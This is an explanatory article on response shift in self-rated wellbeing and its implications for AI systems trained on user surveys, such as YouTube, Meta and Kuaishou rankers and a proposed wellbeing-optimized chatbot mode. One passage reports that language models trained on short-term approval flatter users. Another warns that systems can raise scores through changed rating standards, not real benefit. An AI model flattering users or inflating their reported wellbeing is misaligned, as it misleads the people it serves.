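# Response Shift in Self-Reported Wellbeing and AI Systems Trained on User Reports

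## Self-reported wellbeing and the AI systems that use it as a target

Response shift is a change over time in what a person means when they rate their own health or wellbeing. As a result, the change in their score does not match the change in their actual health or wellbeing. Health researchers have studied response shift for decades in patients, whose illness or treatment can change how they judge their own condition. The same problem now arises for AI because some companies train AI systems on people's ratings of their own satisfaction, and researchers have proposed training language models, the systems behind chatbots, on measures of wellbeing.

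Suppose a woman talks to an AI assistant most evenings, and she rates her satisfaction with her life at 5 out of 10 in January and 7 in April. She may be better off. Perhaps she sleeps well again and has made peace with her sister, and she would have rated such a life a 7 in January too. Or her life and feelings may be much the same, but she uses the scale differently. In January she reserved the top of the scale for the life she had hoped for at twenty, and now, after three months of conversations about gratitude, she gives a 7 to any week without a crisis. Both could also be true, with one point of the increase coming from her life and the other from her changed standard. Her score could also stay at 5 while her life improved, if she came to expect more.

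Nobody can tell from the two numbers which reading is right. If their meaning changed, she may have changed her standard for the numbers, the weight she gives to each part of life, or her idea of what a good life includes. In any of these cases, a developer who rewards the assistant for the full two points is partly rewarding something other than an improvement in her life.

### Types of self-report

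Self-reports of wellbeing differ in what people rate and the period they cover. In the broadest, people rate their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. In one common version, they place their life on a ladder whose top rung is the best life they can imagine for themselves and whose bottom rung is the worst. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reports in its measurement guidelines that by 2023 close to 90% of its members measured life satisfaction in national household surveys. The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that one's life is worthwhile and has meaning).

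Reports of momentary mood measure affect. People soon misremember their moods, so Kudrna, Nanomi Arachchige and colleagues, in a working paper for the OECD, recommend asking about short periods and using diaries in which people reconstruct a day's events and how they felt during them.

Hospitals and drug trials use patient-reported outcome measures, which are standard questionnaires in which patients rate their own health or quality of life. A patient may rate their pain, tiredness and ability to work over the past week, once before treatment and again some months after. Most research on response shift comes from this setting.

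The narrowest self-reports concern one item the person has just seen, such as a video, a post or a chatbot's answer. Technology companies collect these in far greater numbers than any statistics office collects life evaluations, and most of the AI systems described below learn from them.

### Latent wellbeing and the reporting function

Each of these scales records a person's report rather than their latent wellbeing, which is how well they are actually doing or feeling. People turn latent wellbeing into a mark on the scale by some rule, usually unspoken, which the economist Oswald (2008) called the reporting function in *On the Curvature of the Reporting Function*. Richer people report more happiness, but each further step in income adds less to the report, and many researchers took this as proof that extra income adds less and less to happiness itself. Oswald pointed out that the same curve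 would appear if happiness rose in a straight line with income but people were reluctant to mark themselves near the top of the scale.

In his notation, h(y) is a person's actual happiness at income y, and the report is R(y) = r(h(y)), where r is the reporting function. As long as r always rises with h, a higher report means higher happiness, so researchers can learn the direction of an effect, though not its shape unless they know the shape of r. Even learning the direction requires that the person keep using the same reporting function. If the function used by the woman in the example changed between January and April, her latent wellbeing could have risen, stayed the same or fallen while her report moved from 5 to 7.

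Oswald also studied height, where he could observe the reporting function directly because height can be measured. He had 219 university students mark how tall they felt, relative to their own sex, on a line from "very short" to "very tall", and then measured them. Within each sex, felt and measured height correlated at a little over 0.8, and the relation was close to linear. The men still placed themselves higher on average than the women did, at 6.0 against 4.9 out of 10, which suggests that some students were not strictly comparing themselves with their own sex.

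Wellbeing has no such external standard. Researchers can check whether reports correlate with things that should accompany wellbeing, and the OECD's guidelines cite evidence that reports predict later health and success at work. These checks show that the reports carry information, mostly about groups, but they don't establish that a person's 7 in April means the same as their 7 in January.

Schwarz and Strack, in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argue that people judge their wellbeing on the spot from whatever comes to mind, rather than reporting a stable inner quantity. When interviewers asked the same question twice within an hour, the correlation between the two answers did not exceed 0.60. In one experiment, students rated their life satisfaction and reported how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers was −0.12 when the life satisfaction question came first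 and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

Another experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe comes closer to response shift. People who had just recalled three good recent events rated their wellbeing at 8.9 on a scale from 1 to 11, while those who had recalled three bad ones rated it at 7.1. When the events were at least five years old, the pattern reversed, with ratings of 7.5 after good memories and 8.5 after bad ones. Nothing in these people's lives had changed during the few minutes of the experiment. Schwarz and Strack attribute the reversal to people counting recent events as part of their present life but using distant ones as a standard of comparison.

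Such effects have limits. As Schwarz and Strack note, someone in the middle of a divorce will think of the marriage whichever question comes first. The OECD holds that differences in how people use scales are no reason to dismiss the data. That position is reasonable for a statistics office that averages over thousands of people, but it is less reassuring when the same system both influences a person and learns from that person's answers.

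To compare changes across different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If life satisfaction in a group has a standard deviation of 2 points and the average rises from 6.0 to 6.4, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d is calculated from the scores alone, a d of 0.2 could mean either that people's lives have improved or that they now rate the same quality of life higher.

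### Ranking by predicted survey answers at YouTube and Facebook

Recommendation systems were the first AI systems to use self-reports as a target on a large scale. YouTube at first relied heavily on clicks, and in 2012 it added watch time, because people often clicked on a video and then left it. But people sometimes regret what they have spent an evening watching, so YouTube also uses a measure that its 2021 account of the recommendation system calls "valued watchtime". It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Most viewers never answer, so YouTube trained a model on the ratings it received to predict how everyone else would have answered. It uses these survey signals, along with clicks, watch time, shares and likes, to decide what to recommend.

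YouTube holds back some answers from training and compares the model's predictions with them. This tests whether the model predicts ratings, but not whether the ratings still mean the same thing. If viewers in general began to give four stars to videos that they used to give three, the model would learn to predict the higher ratings, and its predictions would still match the held-back answers well.

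*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is why some surveys have had mostly superlative options. One YouTube survey ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Designers who relabel a scale in this way change the reporting function on purpose, whereas response shift changes it without anyone designing or recording the change.

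In 2019, Facebook began asking users whether a post was worth their time. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Facebook, 2019) describes how staff search the answers for signs that a person will find a link worthwhile, then combine these with the type of post, its source and the engagement it has received. Gupta (2021) announced an expansion of these surveys in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now orders the feed using predictions from more than 100 models. It lists the likelihood that a user will find a post worth their time as one of these predictions.

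Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey in which randomly chosen users rate, from 1 to 5, how well the short video they just watched matches their interests. Engineers weight the responses to correct for who was asked and who replied, then convert each one to a yes or no. They use these to train a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Videos with high predicted scores get a modest boost, and those with low scores move down. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

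Reducing the survey's five-point scale to two points removes some noise, but if a user's standard drifts by one point at the dividing line, a no becomes a yes. The survey is also about interests, while Meta describes the model's output as the probability that the user is satisfied with the video, and people can dislike a video on their favorite subject.

### Kuaishou's questionnaire system

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have built questionnaire answers more deeply into the ranking model. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a question shown below the video, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with the options Satisfied, Dissatisfied and Uncertain. It appears only after a user has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Because questions interrupt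 viewing, the company shows one on only about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questions shown, so fewer than one view in 10,000 yields an answer.

There are so few questionnaire answers that data on clicks and watch time would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues give the answers a separate set of adjustable weights inside the model. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three errors. The first measures how badly the main model ranks videos by users' behavior, and the second measures how badly a side network ranks them by questionnaire answers. Minimizing the third pulls the main model, the only one whose ranking reaches users, toward the questionnaire's ordering. This third error uses a version of direct preference optimization, a method that developers of language models use to make preferred responses more likely.

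In a seven-day test on 5.1% of traffic, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% in one part of the platform and 0.53% in another. Dissatisfied answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%, respectively, and time spent in the app rose by 0.40% and 0.34%. The system is now in production.

Li and colleagues checked the answers against users' behavior. Users who chose Satisfied also liked and watched the video more than they usually do, and users who chose Dissatisfied did so less. This is useful evidence but a little circular, since the reason for the questionnaire was that likes and watch time are noisy and biased signs of satisfaction. The system also learns continuously from new answers so that it can follow changes in users' tastes, but it will respond in the same way to a change in how users use the word "satisfied".

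*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper by many of the same engineers, makes the underlying assumption explicit. It describes true satisfaction as an unobservable latent variable and expresses the model's true ranking error as its error on behavioral signals plus a bias term, which arises because behavior and satisfaction differ. The engineers estimate that bias by using the questionnaire as "approximate ground-truth" for satisfaction. Their equations have no term for error in the questionnaire itself.

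### A proposal to optimize language models for wellbeing

All of these systems aim at satisfaction with an item. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, August 2026), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, proposes a more ambitious target, long-term wellbeing. Language models already learn from short-term approval, either from raters who compare two answers or from users' thumbs-up ratings. *Position* argues that this produces flattery when people ask a chatbot about relationships and hard decisions, where what they want to hear often differs from what would help. It calls for providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing.

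They suggest asking willing users again days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use these follow-ups to evaluate the model and later, where research has validated them, to train it. For study-level evaluation, they also name two established questionnaires: the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing, such as relationships and meaning, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements about one's life as a whole.

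Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first consists of features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to see another person's side or separates emotional support from endorsement. The second uses models that predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, so that training need not wait for the outcome. The third compares whole conversations directly and favors those that end in less regret or greater clarity. They would combine these signals with separate targets for truthfulness, helpfulness and the user's agency, and set explicit limits on manipulation.

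They address the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and intrusive to train on. They accept that it is difficult, but answer that the current alternative is to optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a fair reply on noise and privacy, but response shift raises a further difficulty. A longer interval gives a real benefit time to appear, but it also gives the user's standard time to change. Reports of regret have the same problem, because a person who has come to judge a decision as the assistant does may report less regret about it, regardless of how it turned out.

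### Three uses of a report

When users change the standard they use to rate their wellbeing, the harm depends on how the company or researcher uses the score. A system trained on the score learns to do more of whatever raises it, whether users are better off or have just changed how they answer.

Managers use the score as a launch metric to help them decide whether to release a new version. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish launch experiments, which last one or two weeks, from comparisons that typically run for 6 to 12 months against a group that does not receive the new features. Random assignment cancels any drift in standards that both groups share, such as a change of mood in the country, but not drift that the new version causes in its users. Such drift has more time to develop in the longer comparisons.

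A wellbeing score used as evidence in a study informs people's beliefs about a system without automatically changing the system. A mistake in the study can still mislead people, but other researchers can add questions, follow the participants for longer or reanalyze the data.

In practice, companies use survey answers both to train their systems and to evaluate them. Kuaishou trained its system on questionnaire answers and then reported better answers as a sign of success, and Meta did the same with its survey ratings. Both also saw engagement rise, which gave them some evidence apart from the answers, but they had turned to surveys because they were dissatisfied with engagement as a measure.

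### Satisfaction with an item and wellbeing

A system that raises satisfaction with single videos does not necessarily raise wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. On a 0 to 10 scale with a standard deviation of 2, that is less than a tenth of a point. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate a large ranking change and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. In a separate comparison that year, the same change had led to a 0.5% increase in the number of people who gave the platform the highest satisfaction rating. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on wellbeing, because experiments on individuals miss effects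 that work through publishers and society, and small average effects can hide large effects on a few people.

Ratings of single events and ratings of a whole period can move in opposite directions. Schwarz and Strack describe how a terrible event makes more moderate events look good by comparison but lowers the rating of the whole period that includes it. By the same logic, one excellent video could make the next five seem dull and still raise the user's rating of the evening.

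Evidence of response shift in patients should also be applied to the video platforms with caution. A patient who rates quality of life before and after months of cancer treatment has had time and reason to rethink what a good life is. A viewer who taps "Satisfied" seven seconds into a video is judging something much smaller, and the viewer's standard may change faster, more slowly or hardly at all. The patient findings make it a serious possibility that viewers' standards change too, but measuring how much requires studies of the platforms' own users.

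## The three kinds of response shift

Researchers first described response shift in employees and trainees, and later in patients. In 1976 the organizational researcher Golembiewski and two colleagues looked at programs for improving how a workplace runs. Researchers usually judged these programs by giving staff the same questionnaire before and after. Golembiewski's team distinguished three ways the answers could change, calling them alpha, beta and gamma change.

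*The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains alpha, beta and gamma change with ratings of behavior at work. In alpha change, managers really do behave differently, and the staff who rate them use the scale and understand the question as they did before. In beta change, a person rates the same behavior 2 before a program and 3 after it. In gamma change, people come to understand the question differently. A program that teaches staff about "peer leadership" may change what they mean by the phrase, and researchers can then learn almost nothing by comparing ratings from before and after the program.

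Golembiewski held that researchers must rule out gamma and beta change before reading a higher score as alpha change. Bedeian and colleagues add that gamma change is sometimes the purpose of a program, for instance when a company wants all its managers to mean the same thing by peer leadership.

### Howard's dogmatism study

The term "response shift" comes from Howard and his colleagues, who in 1979 published an evaluation of an Air Force communication skills course meant to make people less dogmatic, or less rigid in their opinions. Nimon and Allen (2007) report in *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* that participants' ratings of their own dogmatism were higher after the course than before it. Yet in interviews, participants regarded the course as helpful and had changed their minds about how dogmatic they had been at the start.

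Suppose a participant rated himself 3 out of 10 before the course and 5 after it, on a scale where higher scores are worse. If the course taught him that his first rating should have been 7, he has improved by two points on his new standard, even though his recorded score has worsened by two.

Howard's team then repeated the study with two groups. One group rated themselves before and after the course and reported no change. The other group waited until after the course to rate both how dogmatic they were now and how dogmatic they had been before it, a method called the then-test. In this group, 71% reported becoming less dogmatic, which agreed with participants' written comments. The two groups' ratings of their present dogmatism did not differ significantly, so the different results came from how they rated their starting point.

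This is good evidence that the two ways of asking give different answers, but weaker evidence that the retrospective answers are the accurate ones, because people who have given their time to a course may want to believe it worked. Howard attributed the difference to a changed internal standard, which Golembiewski called beta change. But the interviews would also fit gamma change, if participants had learned to see some habits they once thought harmless as dogmatic.

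### The 1999 definition

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, combined both lines of work and applied them to patients. They wanted to explain puzzling results, such as stable quality of life among people with a life-threatening disease. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-rating on a "target construct", which is whatever the questionnaire is designed to measure, such as pain or quality of life. This meaning can change through recalibration, reprioritization or reconceptualization. Recalibration corresponds to beta change. Golembiewski had grouped the other two together as gamma change, but Sprangers and Schwartz separated out reprioritization to highlight its importance.

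Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard for using a rating scale. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient who rates his chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. He then has renal colic, the acute pain that a kidney stone can cause, and learns that pain can be worse than he had imagined. Afterwards he rates the same back pain at 3. If his doctor had started a new back treatment in the meantime, the doctor might credit it with a two-point improvement that never took place.

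A scale can shift in more than one way. Bedeian and colleagues relate a person's old and new scales with a line, Y = a + bX, where X is a rating on the old scale and Y is the rating the same thing gets on the new one. They estimate the line from people's ratings of ideal conditions at work. If b is 1 and a is not 0, every rating moves by the same amount. If b is not 1, the scale has stretched or shrunk.

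The back patient's rating would drop from 5 to 3 if he now rated every level of pain two points lower (a = −2, b = 1). It would drop by the same amount if he now rated every level at six-tenths of its old value (a = 0, b = 0.6), which seems more natural for someone whose idea of the worst possible pain has grown. In the second case, if his back worsened from an old 5 to an old 6, he would rate it 3.6, and his medical record would still show an improvement.

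Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of life counts towards the overall rating. In an example from Vanier and colleagues, a car crash leaves someone with permanent difficulty moving, and good relationships come to matter more to that person's quality of life than physical functioning does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a patient rates both her physical functioning and her relationships at 8 before the crash and weights them at 60% and 40%, so her overall rating is 8. The crash lowers only her physical functioning, to 4. With her old weights, her overall rating falls to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.6. If she now gives physical functioning 30% and relationships 70%, it falls only to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8.

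Reconceptualization is a change in what a person counts as part of the thing being rated. Vanier and colleagues suggest that someone who has been through depression may come to see exhaustion as part of mental health rather than as a physical matter. Suppose a man rates his mental health by averaging his mood and his freedom from worry, both at 7. After his illness he also counts his energy, which is at 4, so the average drops to 6 even if none of the three has changed. So response shift can lower a score as well as raise it. In this arithmetic, reconceptualization is reprioritization that starts from a weight of zero, so Golembiewski had some reason to treat the two as one.

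### How an illness leads to a changed rating

Sprangers and Schwartz also proposed a causal model. In their diagram, *Response Shift Theoretical Model*, a catalyst, which is a change in health such as the injuries from the car crash, sets off mechanisms, which are the things a person does, thinks and feels to cope. The crash patient might look for support, compare herself with people who are worse off, or give up goals she can no longer reach. What she tries depends partly on antecedents, such as her personality, expectations and social background. The mechanisms may then change her standards, values or idea of quality of life, and so change how she perceives her quality of life.

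The model also has a feedback loop. If a patient still finds her quality of life poor, she may return to the same ways of coping or try new ones. Repeated adjustment of this kind could keep patients' ratings stable while their health changes.

Coping is often hard to distinguish from response shift. In *Extant Definitions and Models of Response Shift*, Vanier quotes a patient who took a while to adjust to a loss of status but is happier in retirement because "work is no longer my life". This could be a mechanism, because the patient has given up a goal, or a response shift, because the patient's values have changed.

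### Rapkin and Schwartz on appraisal

In *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal* (2004), Rapkin and Schwartz found the 1999 model partly circular, because researchers could end up using the same measure for response shift and for the mechanisms or outcomes it was supposed to connect. They proposed studying appraisal, the thinking a person does to arrive at an answer.

They divide appraisal into four processes. A patient who answers a question about quality of life first settles on a frame of reference, the areas of life that she thinks the question covers. She then samples experiences from those areas. She might think of recent instances of pain, or only of times when pain stopped her from doing something. Next she compares each experience with a standard, such as the worst pain she has ever had or what her doctor told her to expect. Finally she combines these judgments,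 weighting some more heavily than others.

Rapkin and Schwartz put this into equations, which come down to

q = w₁(x₁ − o₁) + w₂(x₂ − o₂) + …

Here q is the person's appraised quality of life, each x is an experience, each o is the standard for it, and each w is its weight. Recalibration changes the o's. Reprioritization changes the w's or how the person picks experiences. Reconceptualization changes the areas of life the experiences come from. Rapkin and Schwartz describe a patient frustrated by slow rehabilitation. Her physical performance improves only gradually, but her ratings rise as she adjusts her expectations and begins to enjoy small gains. In the equation, x rises a little and o falls.

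They then define response shift by what is left over after the usual explanations. Suppose a patient's health, treatment, background and coping lead researchers to expect her rating to fall by two points, but it falls by only half a point. The 1.5-point difference counts as response shift to the extent that changes in her appraisal explain it. This avoids the circularity as long as researchers measure appraisal separately from coping and from the rating.

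However, the size of the leftover depends on what the researchers measured. If they did not know about a new painkiller, more of the change would be left unexplained. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, also doubt that appraisal questionnaires measure appraisal separately from quality of life.

### Oort on conditional independence

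In 2005 Oort proposed a definition that requires no theory of coping or appraisal. It builds on conditional independence, a statistical condition for unbiased measurement. Take a large group of people whose back pain is in fact the same. If the measurement is unbiased, the spread of their ratings will be the same whatever else differs among them, including their age, their treatment or the date. In symbols,

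f(X | A, V) = f(X | A)

where X is the rating, A is the actual level of the thing rated, V is any other variable, and f is the distribution of the ratings. Response shift is a case in which this equation fails with time as V. If patients rate the same pain lower in April than in January, the date tells us something about their ratings that their pain does not.

This made the idea precise, but according to Vanier's account it may be too broad, because it includes every bias that differs between the two dates. Oort therefore offered two narrower versions. The first limits V to recalibration, reprioritization or reconceptualization. The second also requires these to occur together with a catalyst, such as a change in health.

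### The definitions of 2021 and 2023

Vanier and colleagues, with Oort among them, put the idea in plainer terms. They define response shift as what occurs "when observed change is not fully explained by target change". Observed change is the change in the score, and target change is the change in the thing that the questionnaire is for. Their formal version is

ψ₁(observed change | target change) ≠ ψ₂(observed change | target change, other variables)

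where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are distributions of the observed change. If we already know how much a patient's back pain has changed, learning that he has had renal colic should not help us predict the change in his rating. If it does help, there is response shift.

Vanier and colleagues also redrew the causal model. The 1999 diagram had one box for perceived quality of life, which left it unclear whether the box represented the patient's condition or the score. The new model shows the two separately, each at two points in time, to distinguish two effects of coping. A tired patient may seek support and become less tired, in which case the score changes because the patient's condition has changed. If coping instead changes how the patient answers at the same level of tiredness, that is response shift. A catalyst can also affect the answer directly, as when someone fills in a questionnaire just after narrowly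 escaping a car accident, with little time to adapt.

In this account, recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization are ways response shift can happen, and there may be others. They are no longer part of its definition.

Vanier and colleagues assumed that a change of meaning lay behind the mismatch, but they left this out of their definition. Sprangers and colleagues put it back in 2023, defining response shift as an effect on observed change that target change cannot account for and that arises because the meaning of the evaluation has changed. They also extended the term from self-ratings to other subjective evaluations, such as a parent's rating of a child or a person's rating of a work of art. In this wider sense, response shift could also affect a user's ratings of videos or chatbot answers.

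Not all researchers accept this version. In *Advancing quality-of-life research by deepening our understanding of response shift*, Rapkin and Schwartz hold that only the appraisal approach fully embodies the 1999 model. In *What should progress in response-shift research look like?* (2021), they call it "less than satisfactory" that the definitions remain unreconciled after 25 years. The 2023 definition is also hard to apply, since Sprangers and colleagues accept that no existing quantitative method can show unequivocally that its results come from a change in meaning.

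### Four hard cases

The definitions agree about the patient with renal colic, but they come apart in less tidy cases. Suppose the crash patient rates her quality of life twice, six months apart, and the second rating is higher. Whether this is response shift depends on the reason and on the definition:

| Reason for the higher rating | 1999 | 2004 | 2005, broadest version | 2021, formula alone | 2023 |
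|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | No | No | No | No |
| A stronger wish to please the interviewer | No | Only if it changed her appraisal | Yes | Yes | No |
| A worse memory of the past month | No | Only if it changed her appraisal | Yes | Yes | No |
| More weight on friendship than on mobility | Yes | Yes, if the rating differs from the expected one | Yes, if the score departs from her actual quality of life | Yes, if the score departs from her actual quality of life | Yes, if the score departs from her actual quality of life |

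Random error, such as ticking 7 instead of 6 by mistake, is not response shift, even though it is "not fully explained by target change". The formula compares two distributions, and slips that scatter ratings in the same way at all times do not make those distributions differ. Vanier and colleagues therefore describe response shift as systematic rather than random.

If a patient is equally eager to please the interviewer both times, the effect cancels out when her scores are compared. But if she has since grown fond of the nurse who asks the questions, her score may rise while her quality of life and her understanding of the question stay the same. Oort's broadest version would include this, and so would the 2021 formula, although Vanier and colleagues tell researchers to rule out such biases before they conclude that response shift has occurred. Sprangers and colleagues explicitly exclude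 it. The 2004 definition is less clear-cut, because Rapkin and Schwartz think that the demands of the interview help to shape a person's frame of reference. The patient's appraisal has changed if she thinks only of her good days in order to please the nurse, but not if she just adds a point to her score.

Memory can distort an ordinary rating, since a question about the past month relies on what the patient remembers. If she now forgets more of her bad days, her score can rise without any change in what she means by it. Memory matters even more when researchers ask people how they were before an event. Howard's team tested for this with students on a semester-long course in helping skills. After the course, the students rated how skilled they had been at the start, then tried to recall their original ratings. On average, the recalled ratings were almost identical to the originals, but both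 differed from the new ratings, so the students remembered their earlier answers but no longer agreed with them. Vanier and colleagues mention an opposing view, from Collins and colleagues in 1985, that failing to recall an old rating may indicate response shift, because a person who uses the scale differently can no longer reproduce the earlier answer.

The patient who now values friendship above mobility is the hardest to classify. Under the 1999 definition, her change of values counts as response shift whether or not it affects her score. If she had changed her weights before the crash, when she rated both friendship and mobility at 8, her overall rating would have stayed at 8. That would still have been response shift under the 1999 definition, but not under the later definitions, which require a mismatch.

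After the crash, her new weights raise her rating from 5.6 to 6.8. Whether the extra 1.2 points are a mismatch depends on what her quality of life consists of. If mobility is still as important to her quality of life as it was before, whatever she now thinks, the score overstates how well she is doing, and this is response shift. If her quality of life depends on what she values now, the score is right, and she is doing better than the old weights imply. Researchers still dispute whether real adaptation like this counts as response shift. Vanier and colleagues acknowledge that their definition seems to conflict with the testimony of disabled people who say that coping transforms quality of life itself.

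## Real adaptation and a changed scale

When people fall ill, their ratings of their lives often drop and then climb partway back, even if the illness remains. After good fortune, ratings can rise and then settle. Two processes could explain these patterns, and both can produce exactly the same numbers. One is hedonic adaptation, in which feelings really do move back towards their earlier level. The other is recalibration (economists call it rescaling or scale norming), in which people grade their feelings differently even though those feelings have not returned to their earlier level.

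### Two models of the same rating

Economists know this problem from the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people. Yet in many countries average satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth, although some economists dispute this. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, set out two models that would each explain a flat trend.

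Let c stand for a person's circumstances, such as income, and a for their aspirations. As before, h is how satisfied the person actually is, and f is the reporting function that turns this into a number. Easterlin's own explanation, often called the hedonic treadmill, is

report = f(h(c, a))

Here satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they aspire to. As their incomes grow, they want more, so the gap and their satisfaction stay the same. They still give the same feeling the same rating.

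The recalibration model is

report = f(h(c), a)

In the changed-scale account, satisfaction depends on circumstances alone, and aspirations affect only the number a person picks to report it. Someone whose income has grown is more satisfied and stays that way. But she has also seen how good a life can be, so she now keeps the top of the scale for lives better than hers. Prati and Senik describe people who recalibrate in this way as grading their lives more strictly, and distinguish them from people on the hedonic treadmill, who become harder to satisfy.

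A researcher with only current ratings can observe c and the report, but not h. In both models c and a rise together and the report stays flat, so a longer series or a larger sample of the same ratings would not distinguish the models. Prati and Senik conclude that no study has definitively separated the two explanations, and they see little reason to think only one applies. The difference matters a great deal for policy. Growth has not made people more satisfied if they are on the treadmill, but if they have recalibrated, it has done so without the surveys showing it.

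### The reporting equation

Prati and Senik assume that people take the bottom of a 0 to 10 scale as the worst possible life and the top as the best, with equal steps in between. They measure latent satisfaction, h, in the units of the scale as people used it in the first survey. In later surveys,

report = (h − k)/d

where k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved and d is the length of the new scale compared with the old one. At the start k is 0 and d is 1, so the report equals h.

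Suppose a person's latent satisfaction stays at 8. If her idea of the best possible life improves while her idea of the worst does not, the scale stretches. With d = 1.1, the top of the scale is at 11 in the old units, and she reports 8/1.1, or about 7.3. If both ends instead move up by two points (k = 2), the scale runs from 2 to 12 in the old units, and she reports 6. A researcher who assumed the scale had not changed would conclude from either report that she had become less satisfied.

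After an illness or injury, the scale may move the other way. Suppose a man rates his life at 7 before a spinal injury, 5 soon after it and 6 a year later. If his scale never changed, he has regained half of what he lost. But his satisfaction may still be at 5, and he may have stopped thinking of the most active lives as possible for him. If the top of his scale has dropped from 10 to about 8.3, d is 0.83 and he reports 5/0.83, or about 6. Lowering both ends of the scale by one point also gives 6, since (5 + 1)/1 = 6. He would also report about 6 if he had partly adapted and his scale had changed less, with latent satisfaction at 5.5 and d at about 0.92.

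The researcher has one current rating and three unknowns, and so needs other information. Prati and Senik use people's memories of their earlier satisfaction, which also contain errors.

Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, describes a further possibility, which he calls a reference point shift, in which a changed standard itself changes how a person feels. Someone shut in by a pandemic lockdown might practice being grateful for her health instead of dwelling on the closed gym. She begins to grade her life more generously, which makes her feel better. In the notation above, aspirations then appear twice: report = f(h(c, a), a).

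Fabian contrasts this with plain adaptation, as when a person with a burn scar stops being embarrassed by it and feels better without changing how he uses the scale. He thinks many positive psychology exercises, including gratitude, work by shifting the reference point. If so, the woman who talked about gratitude with her AI assistant for three months may have had a real improvement because her scale changed.

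### What Brickman found

Many accounts of adaptation rest on a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and two colleagues, who interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralyzed in accidents and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the paralyzed group at 2.96. People often cite the study as proof that lottery winners end up no happier than anyone else and that people paralyzed in accidents become as happy as they were before, although the paralyzed group rated their happiness lower than the controls did.

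The accident victims were less happy than the controls, and the difference was statistically significant, as Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* The winners were slightly happier than the controls. That difference was not significant, but with so few people it could easily have been real. After reporting that the victims were less happy, Brickman's team added that the victims' ratings were still above the middle of the scale and that they were not as unhappy as one might have expected. Prati and Senik suspect that the misquotation began with that sentence.

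The study also had no ratings from before the accident or the lottery win, so it could not show anyone's happiness falling or rising and then returning to its earlier level. The accident victims did rate their past lives higher than the controls rated theirs. Perhaps they really had been happier, but they may also have remembered the past fondly or rated it on a scale they had recalibrated since the accident.

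### Following people into disability

Better evidence comes from panel surveys, which question the same people every year. Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel in which people rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7, and looked at those who became too disabled to work. For 61 of these people, they had at least five consecutive years of ratings. This group's average rating was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later, so they had regained 0.4 of the 1.1 points they lost. In a very small group disabled by accidents, ratings fell by nearly two points and then recovered slightly more than half of that.

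Oswald and Powdthavee then estimated how the effect of a disability depends on how much of the past three years a person has spent disabled. They controlled for income, age and other circumstances, and compared each person with themselves in other years. One group could not work but could still manage housework, stairs, dressing and a ten-minute walk. Their satisfaction was 0.41 points lower at first and about 0.20 points lower after three years, a recovery of roughly half. For people who could not manage one or more of those four activities, the loss shrank from 0.60 to 0.41 points, or by about a third. Among people who stayed in the panel throughout, estimated adaptation was larger, at more than 60% even for severe disability.

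These results depend heavily on the statistical method. When Oswald and Powdthavee also used differences between people, they found no adaptation. The loss grew from 0.63 to 0.77 points for moderate disability and from 0.96 to 1.06 for severe disability. The psychologist Richard Lucas analyzed the same surveys with a method closer to this one and concluded that people essentially do not adapt to disability. Comparisons between people can mislead if those disabled for longer were less satisfied to begin with, which is a reason to prefer comparisons within each person. Still, Oswald and Powdthavee could not fully explain why their answer differed from his.

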